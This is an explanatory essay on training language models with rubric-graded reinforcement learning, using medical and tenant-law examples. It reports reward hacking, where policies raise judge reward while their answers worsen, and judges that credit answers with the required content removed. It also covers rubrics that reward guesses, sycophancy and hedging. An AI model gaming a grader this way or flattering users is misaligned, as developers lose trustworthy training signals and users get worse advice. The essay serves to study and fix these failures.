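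They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with two different judges. In both cases, the reward from the judge rose during training, but the policy got worse at meeting the physicians' criteria, according to scores from a panel of three stronger models.

To test the judges, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a chosen criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. These figures overstate the judges' errors if GPT-5.5 left some of the required content behind, but they are still far above what a developer would want. The same test would be easy to run on legal rubrics. In the tenant example, it would mean deleting every reference to the 30-day limit and checking whether the answer keeps its ten points.

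In their remedy, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. The full method also rewrites unclear criteria during training and gives more weight to criteria the policy often fails.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, the full method raised accuracy on HealthBench's hard questions by 2.5 to 3.2 points for three small models. Removing the evidence checks lowered one model's accuracy by 1.2 points. But another variant of GRPO, without any of these additions, came within a point of the full method for two models and slightly beat it for the third. Each result comes from one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

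The method also reworded 45% of the HealthBench criteria that it trained on. It accepted a new wording only if the change brought the judge's assessments closer to those of a reference panel and a separate review found the meaning unchanged. Even so, a developer who describes such a rubric as written by physicians should have physicians read the final version.

Fan and Yoon also mention a proposal to leave out some criteria at random during training, which should reduce the reward a model can get from exploiting any single loophole. They cite a separate paper, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which distinguishes a judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. A better judge cannot fix such gaps. If no criterion mentions invented cases, an answer that cites one loses no marks for it, however carefully the judge applies the rubric.

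### Silence and error

If a rubric has only positive criteria, an answer that states the tenant's deadline wrongly gets the same mark as one that omits it. The lawyer can add a penalty, as in the five-criterion example, but only if she foresees the mistake.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, leave this to the judge, which marks the content of each criterion as correct (1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). Three language models write criteria independently, and the method keeps only those that all three support. When eight answers to a question earn identical rewards, GRPO has nothing to learn from, so another judge compares them in pairs. The table shows the effect of each step on a four-billion-parameter model and includes a test of following explicit instructions.

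| Training | HealthBench, hard questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 87.25 |
| Criteria from one model (three versions) | 23.56–26.02 | 80.59–82.81 |
| Criteria supported by all three models | 32.71 | 45.29 |
| Plus negative marks for wrong content | 36.40 | 44.36 |
| Plus comparisons to break ties | 38.98 | 74.68 |

Negative marks for errors added 3.7 points on the medical questions. But as the model improved on medicine, it became much worse at following instructions, and the last step only partly reversed this. A law firm would notice if a model gave better advice but ignored a request for a one-paragraph reply.

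All the criteria have equal weight, so an error cancels a correct point. An answer with two correct points and one error scores the same as an answer with one correct point and two omissions. Equal weighting is a poor rule when the error is a dangerous dose or a missed filing deadline.

### Criteria that experts leave out

Two medical experts who did not know the source of the criteria rated those from the full ConRub-Med process as more clinically relevant than those from a single model. Their ratings support the criteria but do not test the trained model's answers. Relying on agreement between models also carries risks in law. If all three models learned the old statute, they will agree on 45 days. Requiring agreement would also discard a warning that only one model produced, such as the danger of cashing a cheque marked "payment in full".

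Zhu and colleagues report that *RubricBench* (2026) found a substantial gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues found that the two kinds produced almost the same training results, but their best model-written rubrics relied on reference answers. Without those answers, the score was 3.9 points lower. Experts may therefore contribute more by knowing the answer than by phrasing the criteria.

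Much expert judgment may also be tacit, as Lin and colleagues argue. One possible way around this is Buckley and colleagues' retrained judge, which learned from physicians' scores without needing them to explain every reason. A developer could use written criteria for the points of law and a judge trained on lawyers' scores for qualities such as practical sense. The trained judge would be harder to inspect than the written criteria, because nobody could read the standard it applies.

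Criteria that look complete may still reward guesses. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens of several cases, about 40 words. On four of five questions about managing a patient, it still earned at least 80% of the available points from their retrained judge. They suggest that the questions may have revealed important details and that the rubrics may reward good guesses. In law, a stock answer that tells every tenant to send a letter, keep copies and check her address could earn many points without using the facts. To detect this, a developer can score an answer written without the facts. If that answer scores well, the rubric needs to give more weight to applying the law to the dates.

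### What rubrics do about the earlier failures

Rubrics protect well against persuasive wrong answers when the author has looked up the law. A criterion that states the 30-day limit helps the judge in the same way as a reference answer. An outdated rubric rewards every answer that gives the old limit until someone corrects the rubric.

They can also reduce sycophancy, because the criteria stay the same whatever the tenant believes. If she claims that the limit is 45 days, an answer that agrees with her still loses the ten points. This protection covers only the questions in the training set. The criteria also don't teach a model to respond to a valid correction unless some of the rubrics reward that.

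Rubrics can reduce the reward for polish. In Akyürek and colleagues' tests, the models with the longest answers scored lower than the top models, whose answers were just over half as long. The tests compared finished models, so they do not show what happens when a model is trained against such criteria.

Over-confidence is harder to address. PRBench has a category of criteria for handling uncertainty, and a lawyer could write one that awards points for saying that the courts are split on whether a text message counts as written notice. But a grader that gives credit for empty statements may accept a general remark that the law can be unclear, which would teach the model to hedge everything.

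The size of the penalties also limits how cautious a model can become through training on a rubric. Under the marking rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a model waits until it is 75% sure only if a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one earns. A deadline worth 10 points would therefore need a penalty of 30, but PRBench's scale stops at 10, which puts the threshold at 50%. When Gunjal and colleagues marked criteria separately, they gave an essential point a weight of 1.0 and a pitfall 0.9, which would put the threshold at 47%.

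Experts still disagree, but their disagreement is easier to see. Suppose answer C applies the 30-day limit, demands the full deposit and includes a letter, but omits the forwarding address. With the weights in the example, it scores 0.85, below answer A's 0.90. A lawyer who believes that most tenants will never see a lawyer might give the letter 6 points instead of 2, which would raise C's score to 0.88 and lower A's to 0.75. Two lawyers could therefore accept all five criteria as valid but weight them differently, and so train the model to give different advice.

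An advantage of separate marking is that the judge's marks do not depend on the weights. A developer can therefore collect weights from several lawyers, apply each set to the same marks with almost no extra work, and find the questions on which the ranking of the answers changes. The lawyers need to discuss those questions before anyone trains on an average of their weights.
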